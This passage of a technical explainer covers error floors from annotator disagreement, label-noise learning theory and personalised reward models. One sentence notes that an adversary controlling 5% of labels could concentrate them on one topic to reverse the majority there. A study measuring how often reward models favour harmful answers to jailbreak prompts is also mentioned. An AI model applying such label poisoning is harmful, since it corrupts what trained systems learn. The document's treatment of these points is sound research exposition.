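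### Splitting the votes

Scoring Vision Transformer against CIFAR-10H labels removed the mismatch, but it meant that the floor and the test labels came from the same votes. The direct estimator measures the error of guessing the majority of those votes. No model can beat that error on average, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a floor that was too low.

Researchers can estimate the error floor by splitting the votes on each item, making a guess from one part and scoring it against the other. A common version subtracts the leave-one-out score, as used in the design study, from one. This estimate tends to be too high, because a small panel's majority is sometimes the less likely label. In the three-group example, the expected estimate is 26.0% with three votes per item, 22.7% with five and 20.7% with ten.

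The direct estimate is too low and the split estimate is too high, so the true floor of 20% lies between them. The estimates are 13% and 26% with three votes per item, and 17.4% and 20.7% with ten. This works only if the evaluators vote independently. If they copied one another, both estimates would be too low.

### The floor for emotion labels

Inoshita applied several estimators to GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that annotators labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Each comment has about 3.4 annotators on average. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the direct estimator gave a floor of 25.8%. An estimator called NSB, which starts by assuming that every level of uncertainty is about equally likely, gave 39.1%, and empirical Bayes gave about 38%.

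Empirical Bayes uses the whole dataset to interpret the votes on each item. In the three-group example, 61% of items would receive a unanimous vote from three evaluators, and the direct estimator assigns all of them a floor of 0. But about 30% of these unanimous items belong to the leaning or even groups. Someone who knew the sizes of the three groups could calculate that the average floor is 13% on unanimous items and 31% on items with a 2–1 vote. Weighting these by how often they occur gives 20%, the correct figure.

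In practice the researcher has to infer the groups from the same few votes. If the answers appear in random order, the researcher can learn only the overall disagreement rate from three votes per comparison, and many different datasets have the same rate. In the example, the error floors of these datasets range from 15.4% to 26%. A researcher using this method chooses among them by assuming a particular mathematical form for the label probabilities.

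Inoshita tested the estimators on simulated data with a true floor of 26.1%:

| Estimator | Average error, 3 votes | Average error, 5 votes | 95% intervals that contained the floor (3 votes / 5 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −7.2 points | −4.4 points | 0% / 0% |
| Empirical Bayes | +0.1 points | +0.3 points | 75% / 89% |
| NSB | +6.4 points | +4.0 points | 0% / 0% |

The intervals came from bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the items. This measures the variation due to which items were sampled, but every resample has the same few votes per item and therefore the same bias, so a narrow interval can miss the true floor entirely. The range from the direct estimate to the NSB estimate contained the true floor in all 100 simulated datasets. The simulation favoured empirical Bayes, because the label probabilities came from the same family of distributions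 that the method assumes.

The choice of estimator can greatly change how much of a model's error appears irreducible. Inoshita split each comment's annotators into two groups, estimated the floor from the first and scored a public emotion classifier against the second. The classifier's error was 38.8%. The irreducible share of that error, meaning the floor divided by the error, ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on the estimator and the treatment of careless labels. If the share is 0.38, better learning could remove most of the error. A share above 1 puts the classifier's error below the floor, which is impossible on average, so Inoshita treats such values as a warning that something is wrong with the comparison.

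The error floor can't be higher than any classifier's error. The best of the five classifiers that Inoshita tested had an error of 38.2%, so NSB's estimate of 39.1% is probably a little too high. There is no equally simple way to raise the lower end of the range.

Inoshita accepts a claim only if it holds for the lowest estimate under every setting tried. The only claim that met this standard is that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible. The study is a single-author preprint, so its exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the estimators disagree, as the theory predicts for three or four labels per item.

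### Carelessness or ambiguity?

The 33% figure also depends on a correction for careless annotators. Inoshita assumes that annotator a gives a considered label with probability 1 − ε_a and otherwise picks one at random. Each annotator labelled many comments, so someone who often disagrees with the others on otherwise clear comments gets a high estimated ε_a. This correction lowered the irreducible share from about 0.52 to 0.38 with the direct estimator.

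Three labels per comment are too few to separate carelessness from real ambiguity reliably. If two annotators choose "anger" and one chooses "sadness", the third may have clicked the wrong option or read the comment differently. In a simulation that matched the label counts in GoEmotions, the method estimated the average rate of carelessness at 37.5% when it was 21.2%. It ranked the annotators well but treated much of the real ambiguity as carelessness, so it estimated the error floor at 21.6% when it was 37.3%. The estimates of carelessness became accurate only with about 15 labels per comment.

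Whether to correct the error floor for annotators' careless mistakes depends on what it is meant to measure. Inoshita's classifier was scored against uncorrected labels, so the floor for that comparison should include these mistakes. The uncorrected direct estimate already tends to be too low, which suggests that at least about half of the classifier's error is irreducible. The correction makes sense for estimating how much annotators would still disagree if they were all paying attention, and a short retest would help with that.

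### A procedure for a preference dataset

A developer can estimate the error floor for a set of comparisons by collecting repeated votes on a random sample of them, as long as the sample includes both easy and contested comparisons. The evaluators should come from the same pool as those who produced the test labels, see the same instructions and interface, and judge independently. Each comparison should go to a new random selection of evaluators.

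The main decision is how to divide the budget between items and votes. Here are the expected results for the three-group dataset, whose true floor is 20%, with a budget of 20,000 votes:

| Items × votes per item | Direct estimate | Split estimate | Range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 × 5 | 15.4% | 22.7% | 14.9% to 23.5% |
| 2,000 × 10 | 17.4% | 20.7% | 16.7% to 21.8% |
| 800 × 25 | 18.4% | 20.1% | 17.3% to 21.4% |
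| 400 × 50 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 17.3% to 21.9% |

The range in the last column runs from the lower end of the direct estimate's 95% interval to the upper end of the split estimate's. With five votes per item, most of the range's width comes from bias, which more items wouldn't reduce, while with 50 votes most of it comes from having only 400 items. Between 10 and 25 votes on each of 800 to 2,000 items is a reasonable choice here, and probably for other datasets with a similar mix. If that costs too much, reducing the number of items is better than going back to three votes each. Even 500 items with ten votes each would give a range of about 16% to 23%, which is narrower than the range for 4,000 items with five votes each.

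The developer should report the whole range instead of its midpoint, and state the evaluator pool, the instructions and the number of votes per item. If a tested model's error is below the top of the range, that error, with its own margin, can replace the top. Bootstrapping should resample evaluators as well as items, because the 40 contractors are a sample of the people who might have done the work.

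The developer should then measure the reward model's error against the same pool's votes, on items the model was not trained on. With 2,000 items and ten votes each, an error of 23% would be between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points above the floor, before allowing for sampling error in the 23%. The developer could conclude that at least 73% of the model's error is irreducible.

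## Does noise in the training labels keep a model from reaching the floor?

Random noise in the training labels doesn't stop a model from reaching the floor if the developer collects enough labels, and the model can become more accurate than the evaluators who labelled its training data. More labels don't fix mistakes that evaluators repeat on the same kind of item, because the model learns those mistakes too.

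### Two ways to count a model's errors

Suppose every item has one right label, and evaluators mislabel a random 20% of items. A model that has learned every right label has a 20% error against evaluators' new labels, which is the floor, but no error against the right labels.

More generally, let evaluators slip at rate ρ (rho), and let the model be wrong on a share e of items. The model disagrees with a new label if it is right and the evaluator slips, or if it is wrong and the evaluator doesn't slip:

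$$(1-e)\rho + e(1-\rho) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,e$$

With 20% slips, a measured error of 23% means that the model is wrong on only 5% of items.

On a matter of taste, the right label can be the one that most of the pool would choose. Minority verdicts then count as noise, and each item's flip rate is min(η, 1 − η).

### Flips at the same rate everywhere

The mildest kind of noise is symmetric: the recorded label flips with probability ρ, whatever the item and whatever the evaluator meant to choose. Let η(x) be the label probability without flips and η̃(x) the label probability with them. A recorded 1 is either an intended 1 that didn't flip or an intended 0 that did, so

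$$\tilde\eta = (1-\rho)\eta + \rho(1-\eta) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\rho)\big(\eta-\tfrac12\big)$$

Flips move every label probability towards one half by the same proportion. If the flip rate ρ is below one half, no probability crosses one half, so the best guess for every item stays the same. But the more likely label's lead shrinks, so detecting it takes more labels.

| Flip rate ρ | Share of the lead that remains, 1 − 2ρ | η̃ for a leaning item (η = 0.75) | Labels needed, relative to almost no flips |
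|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 6.25 times |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 100 times |

The last column is 1/(1 − 2ρ)². The factor is squared because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. If flips halve the lead, the sampling error has to halve too, which takes four times as many labels.

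Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that this many labels are enough. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from searches that sometimes miss a hidden stash. The official has N possible rules, one of them right, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest search results. By the formula above, the right rule disagrees at rate ρ, and a rule with an error above ε disagrees at a rate above ρ + (1 − 2ρ)ε. The official needs enough results to make it unlikely that luck closes this gap. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

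$$m \ge \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\rho)^2}$$

The number of rules matters much less than the noise. With δ = 0.05, choosing among a million rules takes about 1.65 times as many labels as choosing among a thousand.

The official doesn't need to know ρ in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate among the rules is an estimate of it. But if none of the rules is right, the estimate also includes the error of the best one. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take an impractical amount of computing, even for simple kinds of rules.

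A better learning method can't remove the need for more examples when labels are noisier. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, calculate a minimum number of examples by dividing the information needed to identify the right rule by the information in one noisy example. A label that flips 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits about the intended label, and one that flips 40% of the time carries at most 0.03 bits, an 18-fold difference that is close to the 16-fold difference in the table.

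### More votes or more items?

To reduce the effect of slips, a developer might collect three votes per item and train on the majority. With 30% flips, the majority of three is wrong 21.6% of the time, which lowers the multiplier from 6.25 to 3.1. But each item now needs three votes, so the total is 9.3 votes for every one needed without flips, compared with 6.25 for single votes. Single votes on new items are therefore better for training, as long as new items are cheap. The developer still needs repeated votes to estimate the floor.

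Extra votes make more sense when items are scarce or the alternative is an expensive expert. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) shows that any combination of labellers is equivalent to a single labeller who provides the same amount of information, so several mediocre labellers can match one expert. For example, if there are two equally common labels, three independent labellers who are each wrong 30% of the time together provide 0.31 bits of information about the correct label, while an expert who is wrong 20% of the time provides 0.28 bits.

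### Symmetric flips in a reward model

Symmetric label flips don't change the best guess for any pair, but they can still cause a reward model to learn a wrong ranking. The Bradley–Terry formula allows probabilities up to 1, but if 30% of labels are flipped, the recorded probability can't exceed 0.7. Large reward gaps therefore shrink much more than small ones.

Suppose answer A is 4 points better than C, B is 1.5 points better than D, and D is 1.5 points better than C, so A is 1 point better than B. The training data include the pairs A–C, B–D and D–C, but not A–B. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the probability of choosing A over C falls from 0.98 to 0.69, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.81 points. Each 1.5-point gap shrinks to 0.52, which puts B 1.04 points above C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, even though it orders all three training pairs correctly.

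More labels won't correct this, because the reward model already fits the recorded probabilities exactly. If the developer knows ρ, they can recover the original gaps by changing the model's formula for the probability of the recorded choice to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)σ(gap). Direct comparisons between A and B would also help.

### When one label flips more often than the other

Evaluators who look for harmful content may miss it more often than they see it where there is none. Suppose they mark 40% of harmful answers as acceptable, but only 5% of acceptable answers as harmful. This is class-dependent noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's correct label.

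Let label 1 mean "harmful", with flip rate ρ₁ = 0.4, and let ρ₀ = 0.05 be the flip rate for acceptable answers. Then

$$\tilde\eta = (1-\rho_1)\eta + \rho_0(1-\eta) = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\eta$$

or 0.05 + 0.55η in the example. A model that predicts the more likely recorded label guesses "harmful" when η̃ is above one half, which requires

$$\eta > \frac{\tfrac12-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

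The model would pass an answer with an 80% chance of being harmful. More labels would only make it apply this wrong threshold more precisely.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives two corrections. The first is to move the threshold. An answer with η = 0.5 has η̃ = 0.05 + 0.275 = 0.325, so the model should guess "harmful" whenever η̃ is above 0.325. The second achieves the same result in training, by giving mistakes on recorded "harmful" labels a weight of 0.675 and mistakes on recorded "acceptable" labels a weight of 0.325.

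The other correction changes the loss. Let ℓ₁ be the loss that a prediction would incur if the answer were harmful, and ℓ₀ the loss if it were acceptable. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\rho_0)\,\ell_1-\rho_1\,\ell_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}\ \text{ for a recorded 1,}\qquad \frac{(1-\rho_1)\,\ell_0-\rho_0\,\ell_1}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}\ \text{ for a recorded 0.}$$

For a harmful answer, evaluators record 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The average corrected loss is then

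$$\frac{0.6\,(0.95\,\ell_1-0.4\,\ell_0)+0.4\,(0.6\,\ell_0-0.05\,\ell_1)}{0.55}=\ell_1$$

which is the loss that the right label would have produced. The same cancellation works for acceptable answers. Dividing by 0.55 also magnifies random variation, so the developer needs more labels, and the cost rises steeply as the two flip rates together approach 1. On an artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the training labels corrupted.

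Both corrections need the flip rates, or at least good settings for them. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) optimises the correction's two parameters instead of setting them equal to the flip rates. But the developer can't choose the threshold by checking accuracy on more noisy labels, because the uncorrected threshold always scores highest on them. The developer can instead work out both flip rates from items whose correct labels are certain. In the example, η̃ would be 0.6 for a definitely harmful answer and 0.05 for a definitely acceptable one.

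Class-dependent noise does less damage when only the ranking matters. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points out that a learner can get the best scoring function directly from the noisy labels, and only the threshold is hard to find. In comparisons, if careless evaluators tend to click the first answer, shuffling the order makes label flips equally likely in both directions, at the average of the two original rates.

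### Why label probabilities near one half slow learning

Flip rates also vary between items. If the target is the pool's likelier label, flip rates are highest on the most contested items. Learning theory has two standard conditions for this case, and both restrict the lead |2η(x) − 1|.

The Massart condition requires a lead of at least h on every item, for some h above zero. The Tsybakov condition allows smaller leads but requires the share of items with a lead of at most t to be no more than Ct^α, for some constants C and α. For example, if label probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 10% of items have a lead below 0.1 and 20% have a lead below 0.2, so α is 1. A larger α means fewer items with small leads.

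The conditions determine how fast the excess error can fall. In this table, n is the number of labels and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the available rules can label in every possible way. The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors, and apply when the Bayes classifier is among the available rules.

| Condition | Excess error | Labels needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
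| None | √(V/n) | 100 times as many |
| Tsybakov with α = 1 | (V/n)^(2/3) | 32 times as many |
| Massart with lead h | V/(nh) | 10 times as many |

For a general α, the exponent in the middle row is (1 + α)/(2 + α).

The slow rate can be seen in a simple learner that has n labels for one kind of item and predicts the majority label. If the likelier label has a lead of γ, a wrong majority raises the expected error by γ and occurs with probability at most e^(−nγ²/2). The expected added error is therefore at most γe^(−nγ²/2), a bound that is largest when γ = 1/√n. With 100 labels, that is a lead of 0.1, or η = 0.55. When the lead is much larger, the majority is rarely wrong, and when it is much smaller, a wrong majority adds little error. With 10,000 labels, the bound is largest at a lead of 0.01. The Massart condition rules out leads smaller than h, so learning speeds up once n is well above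 1/h².

In the three-group dataset, mistakes on the even items add no excess error, so the smallest lead that matters is the leaning items' 0.5. If the even items had η = 0.52 instead, h would be 0.04 and the Massart guarantee would need 12.5 times as many labels, although mistakes on those items would still add very little excess error.

The same framework covers symmetric noise. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that symmetric flips correspond to distributions with a large margin. If every item has one right label and labels flip at rate ρ, the right label leads by exactly 1 − 2ρ on every item, so the Massart rate is V/(n(1 − 2ρ)). This rate is the excess error against noisy labels. Dividing it by 1 − 2ρ gives the error against the right labels, which contains the 1/(1 − 2ρ)² factor from the first table.

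Devroye and Lugosi (1995) showed that a model needs many more examples to get within a given distance of the error floor when the floor is above zero. Getting within one percentage point takes on the order of 100 × V labels when the floor is zero, where V is the VC dimension of the model class, and 10,000 × V when it is not, unless a further condition holds. Theory for error-free labels therefore greatly understates how much preference data a developer needs.

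### When the noise depends on the item

Everything so far assumes that the right label stays the more likely one, or that a known correction can restore it. Neither has to be true. Here are two explanations of the labels for the question about February 1900:

| Right label | Evaluators who get it wrong | Evaluators who choose "29" |
|---|---|---|
| "29" | 30% | 70% |
| "28" | 70% | 70% |

Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels would not help us decide between them. A calendar settles the question, but it provides information that the labels don't contain. Statisticians say that the right label is not identifiable from the labels alone.

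A low average noise rate doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Angluin and Laird, the correct label for both items, a and b, is "positive". Item a makes up 10% of the data, and its label flips 60% of the time. Item b makes up 90%, and its label flips 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that labels a negative and b positive disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner with unlimited data would choose it and always mislabel a.

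In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) calculate how much error label noise can force on any learning method. They measure the share of each item's lead that survives the noise, (η̃ − ½)/(η − ½), where η and η̃ are the probabilities of a given label before and after noise. They count this share as zero if the noise reverses the lead. Symmetric flips at rate ρ give 1 − 2ρ for every item. If the noise may reverse or nearly erase the lead on a share ε of items, then with two possible labels every method has a worst-case excess error of at least ε/2, however many training labels it gets. For example, if the noise could reverse the lead on 10% of items, no method could guarantee an excess error below 5 percentage points.

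The same paper proves that, in the worst case, no method can do much better than ignoring the noise and training on the recorded labels as if they were right. This keeps the excess error to at most ε, plus a term that disappears as the data grow. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, with a minimum error proportional to the noise level.

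With two possible labels, flip rates can vary from item to item without changing the best guess if, on each item, both labels flip at the same rate and that rate is below one half. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that no weaker condition on the flips protects every possible dataset. If every item has one certain right label, evaluators only need to choose it more often than any other. With ten possible labels, nearly 90% of the training labels could then be wrong without changing the best guess.

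Deliberate corruption of labels does more harm than random noise at the same rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy despite random flips at a rate below one half, but if an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, the corruption rate is essentially a lower limit on the error. An adversary who controls 5% of the labels could concentrate them on one topic and reverse the majority there.

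### Assumptions that make the right label recoverable

Researchers can solve the February problem only by adding information or assumptions. According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), the most common assumption is that noise depends on the right label but not otherwise on the item, which is the class-dependent case. With K labels, the developer then has K² fixed flip rates to estimate. Without the assumption, each of those rates becomes a function of the whole item, as *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains. That paper's solution is to collect a confidence score with each label.

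Several labels per item can help too. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an item's flip rates. However, the method behind such results identifies the labels only up to a swap of their names. It can't distinguish the two rows of the February table without assuming that evaluators are right more often than wrong, which is the point in doubt. Shared mistakes can also break the independence that the method needs. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that, for items that can have several labels at once, three noisy labels aren't enough if a particular pair of them remains correlated.

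*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) instead divides the item into a part that determines the right label and a part that leads to label noise. In the February item, the number of days would belong to the first part and the friendly tone to the second. A developer could then vary the tone, keep the number fixed and measure how much the labels change. But for a question such as "which answer is more helpful?", someone first has to decide whether friendliness is noise or part of helpfulness.

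Without such outside information, a model learns systematic error as if it were the target. For example, two models could each have unlimited training data, one from evaluators who make random mistakes in 10% of their judgements, and the other from evaluators who make no random mistakes but share misconceptions about 10% of items.

| | Random slips | Shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error against new labels | 10% | 0% |
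| Model's error against the right labels | 0% | 10% |

A developer who tests both models on new labels would conclude that the second one is better.

### Experiments with noisy labels

Large neural networks can memorise individual labels, including the flipped ones. The nearest-neighbour rule is an extreme case. With 20% of labels flipped and unlimited data, it is wrong on 20% of items because it copies the flipped labels along with the rest.

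Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues observed this kind of damage in image recognition. When they trained a whole network on CIFAR pictures with symmetric label flips, its accuracy fell as the flip rate rose. When they instead trained only a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels, accuracy barely changed over a wide range of flip rates.

They repeated the test with CIFAR-10N, which contains people's actual labelling mistakes. These depend on the picture, so this is a harder test than random flips. Training on combined labels from several people gave 98.69% accuracy, and training on the worst set of labels, 40.21% of which were wrong, gave 95.71%. The researchers estimate that the most common recorded label was wrong on at most 4% of pictures, which would explain why so many mistakes lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Mistakes may do more harm in preference data,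 because every wrong choice in a comparison goes to the same answer instead of being spread across nine wrong labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested how label noise affects reward models, using the simulated comparisons in which 33.6% of labels favour the answer with the lower reward. They trained reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on these labels, and others on noiseless labels for the same pairs, increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they selected the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt and measured that answer's true reward.

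The best achievable reward rose roughly in line with √(log M), with or without noise. For the smaller model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. For the larger model, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. The shape of the curve therefore stayed mostly intact, but these figures don't measure how much noise lowered the reward. The researchers suggest that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

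There is reason to expect label noise to lower the reward only modestly. If the flips were symmetric, a rate of 33.6% would make 300,000 comparisons about as informative as 32,000 noiseless ones. But √(log M) grows so slowly at this scale that losing nine tenths of the data would lower the reward by only about 10%, if reward were exactly proportional to √(log M).

The noise in this experiment is also mild because it falls mostly on close pairs and never makes the worse answer the more likely choice. If small reward gaps are as common as a smooth distribution implies, this is the Tsybakov case with α = 1. How often evaluators choose the worse answer even indicates how close the two answers are, whereas noiseless labels give only their order.

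We can therefore learn little about shared mistakes from experiments with random noise. One source of shared mistakes is what evaluators believe about the system they are training, which Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An evaluator who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, but a less capable car that follows this preference could drive off the cliff.

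Dandekar and colleagues primed people to change their beliefs about the system's abilities, and their preferences changed too. In simulations, labels from evaluators who assumed the system would behave perfectly often produced worse results than labels from evaluators with more realistic expectations. Collecting more labels from overconfident evaluators would only train the car to take the cliff road more reliably.

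## How much disagreement becomes predictable once the evaluator is known?

Suppose half of the evaluators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and each chooses their preferred length 95% of the time. If two answers differ only in length, a predictor that is given only the answers has an error floor of 50%, while one that is also given the evaluator's preference has a floor of 5%. The labels are the same in both cases, so the error floor depends on the information the predictor is given.

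### How far the floor can fall

Let p_i be the probability that evaluator i gives an item label 1, so that η is the average of p_i over the pool. The function min(η, 1 − η) is concave: it rises in a straight line to a peak at one half and then falls again. The average of a concave function over several points is never higher than its value at their average, so

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\min\{p_i,\,1-p_i\}\big] \;\le\; \min\{\eta,\,1-\eta\}$$

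The left side is the floor for a predictor that receives the evaluator's identity, and the right side is the floor for one that doesn't. If the pool leans towards label 1, the difference between them is

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\max\{0,\;1-2p_i\}\big]$$

Only evaluators who lean against the majority contribute to this difference, because theirs are the only verdicts for which the best guess changes. Three pools that all choose "29" for the February item 70% of the time show how much this matters:

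| Pool | Floor without identity | Floor with identity |
|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose "29", 30% always choose "28" | 30% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses "29" with probability 0.7 | 30% | 30% |
| Half choose "29" with probability 0.9, half with probability 0.5 | 30% | 30% |

In the last pool the evaluators differ, but none favours "28", so "29" remains the best guess for all of them. Knowing the evaluator still improves the predicted probabilities and lowers the log loss floor from 0.88 to 0.73 bits.

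### The ceiling for one evaluator

Even a model with complete information about Ruth's tastes can't predict her slips and changes of mind. The agreement range from the earlier section also applies to retests, if we compare Ruth's two verdicts on each item instead of two evaluators' verdicts. If she repeats 80% of her choices, the best possible accuracy in predicting them is between 80% and 88.7%.

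For the ten people who repeated 68% of their choices between chatbot answers after three days, the ceiling on prediction accuracy would be between 68% and 80%, though the margin of error is wide with so few people. Both ranges would be too high if people remembered their earlier judgements.

Retests can also show that knowing who the annotator is must improve prediction. In Mozetič and colleagues' German Twitter data, labelled mostly by two people, annotators agreed with each other on 49.7% of tweets and with their own earlier labels on 81.4%. A model that doesn't know the annotator has to make the same prediction for both people, so it can match only one of them where they disagree. If the two labelled equal shares, it can match at most about 75% of their labels (0.497 + 0.503/2). Knowing the annotator raises that limit to at least about 81%, because a person's earlier label matches their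 next one that often.

### What a pooled reward model learns

Most reward models receive no information about the evaluator. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the evaluator's identity or the criterion they were applying.

They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an evaluator prefers the answer to an alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs of answers are compared equally often, and that the model can give each answer any reward.

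The Borda ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Most evaluators prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but the reward model ranks B first. If we fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these percentages, it predicts that 58% of evaluators would choose B over A, but only 40% would. This happens because each answer has a single reward, so the minority's preference for C over A also lowers A's predicted chances against B.

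In this example, the ranking A, B, C matches the majority on every pair, which no ranking could do in the earlier example of circular preferences. It would predict 73.3% of the verdicts. The reward model could represent that ranking, but training it to minimise log loss produces the ranking B, A, C, which predicts only 66.7%. A model given each evaluator's group could predict every verdict.

Evaluators can also gain from lying under this rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first.

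A pooled model can follow the majority and still miss how much an answer matters to the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose the information lowers benefit by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. Average benefit rises by 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons go against including the information. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the evaluator feels.

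The researchers propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible rewards for each answer, for example as a mean and a variance. A high variance suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer. They tested the model on Anthropic's preference data, in which some evaluators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in rewards for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without recording which dataset each comparison came from.

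A distribution describes disagreement without making individual verdicts more predictable. The model with means and variances predicted 68.4% of helpfulness verdicts, almost the same as an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data (68.2%). An ordinary model trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted 72.6%, despite having fewer examples. Separating the two criteria therefore raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

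Using the distribution can still make a model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. The ordinary combined model gave the harmful answer a higher reward than the safe one on 25.1% of them. A version of the new model that scored each answer using a value near the bottom of its distribution did so on 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

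### Predicting each evaluator separately

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tried to predict the labels of 18 annotators who had looked for hate speech in 27,665 social media posts. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the hate speech and raises few false alarms. A model trained on majority labels scored 57.3 at predicting the majority label. Training a separate model for each annotator and taking a majority vote scored only 53.5, because each model learned from one person's labels. The best design was a single model with a separate final layer for each annotator and all other layers shared. The majority vote of its predictions scored 59.5.

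This design needs many labels from each person. The shared model beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions in GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by 82 annotators. After the researchers removed the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, the shared model did better on four, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. The researchers didn't test the majority-label model on individual labels, so their results don't show how much the annotator's identity improved those predictions.

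Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, did make that comparison. Their data contained 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. For an individual's rating of a new comment, the average errors were:

| Information about the annotator | Average error, all annotators |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Group only, such as race, age and politics | 0.81 |
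| Group and identity | 0.61 |

Group information accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The pooled model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which the full model reduced to 0.65. Knowing who was on a ten-person panel also reduced the error in predicting the panel's average rating from 0.41 to 0.27, since the average of a small panel depends on its members.

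*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, and five datasets on subjects such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding an annotator's age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions slightly, and adding an identification number improved them much more. Neither helped for annotators who were absent from the training data. The demographic details had mainly helped with annotators whose combination of details was unique, so the model was probably using them to identify individuals.

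The same problem makes some other results hard to interpret. Leonardelli and colleagues report that one team in their 2025 competition improved its accuracy by including annotators' nationality and ethnicity. But two of the competition's four datasets had only four annotators each, so a few personal details could easily identify each of them.

A new evaluator's judgements are easier to predict if the evaluator first labels a few items. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put ten of an annotator's earlier labels into a language model's prompt and asked the model to predict the next one. They found this effective, and combining the predictions for individual annotators also gave competitive soft labels.

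### The cost of having few labels per person

The number of labels a developer needs from each person depends on how strongly people differ. In the pool that splits over length, one earlier choice reveals a person's type 95% of the time. Predicting from that single choice gives an error of 9.5%, close to the floor of 5%.

Now suppose the tastes are weaker, so that half of the evaluators choose the shorter answer 55% of the time and the other half choose it 45% of the time. Knowing an evaluator's group lowers the error floor from 50% to 45%. But the majority of 15 earlier choices identifies the right group only about 65% of the time, so predictions based on it are still wrong 48.5% of the time. Real tastes also involve more than length, so the same 15 labels would have to be used to estimate many preferences.

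Grouping annotators can reduce this problem. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), a paper on subjective language tasks, clusters annotators who tend to agree and trains on each cluster's combined labels. It reports better results than training on majority labels or training one model per annotator. This is presumably because each group provides more labels than one person does, while the grouping keeps some of the differences between people.

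### Personalised reward models

Recent tests on chatbot preferences have been less encouraging than the work on toxicity. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that combines weights shared by all users with each user's deviations from them. Both apply to features that an existing reward model extracts from the answers. After training, the researchers could set every deviation to zero and measure how much accuracy the deviations had added.

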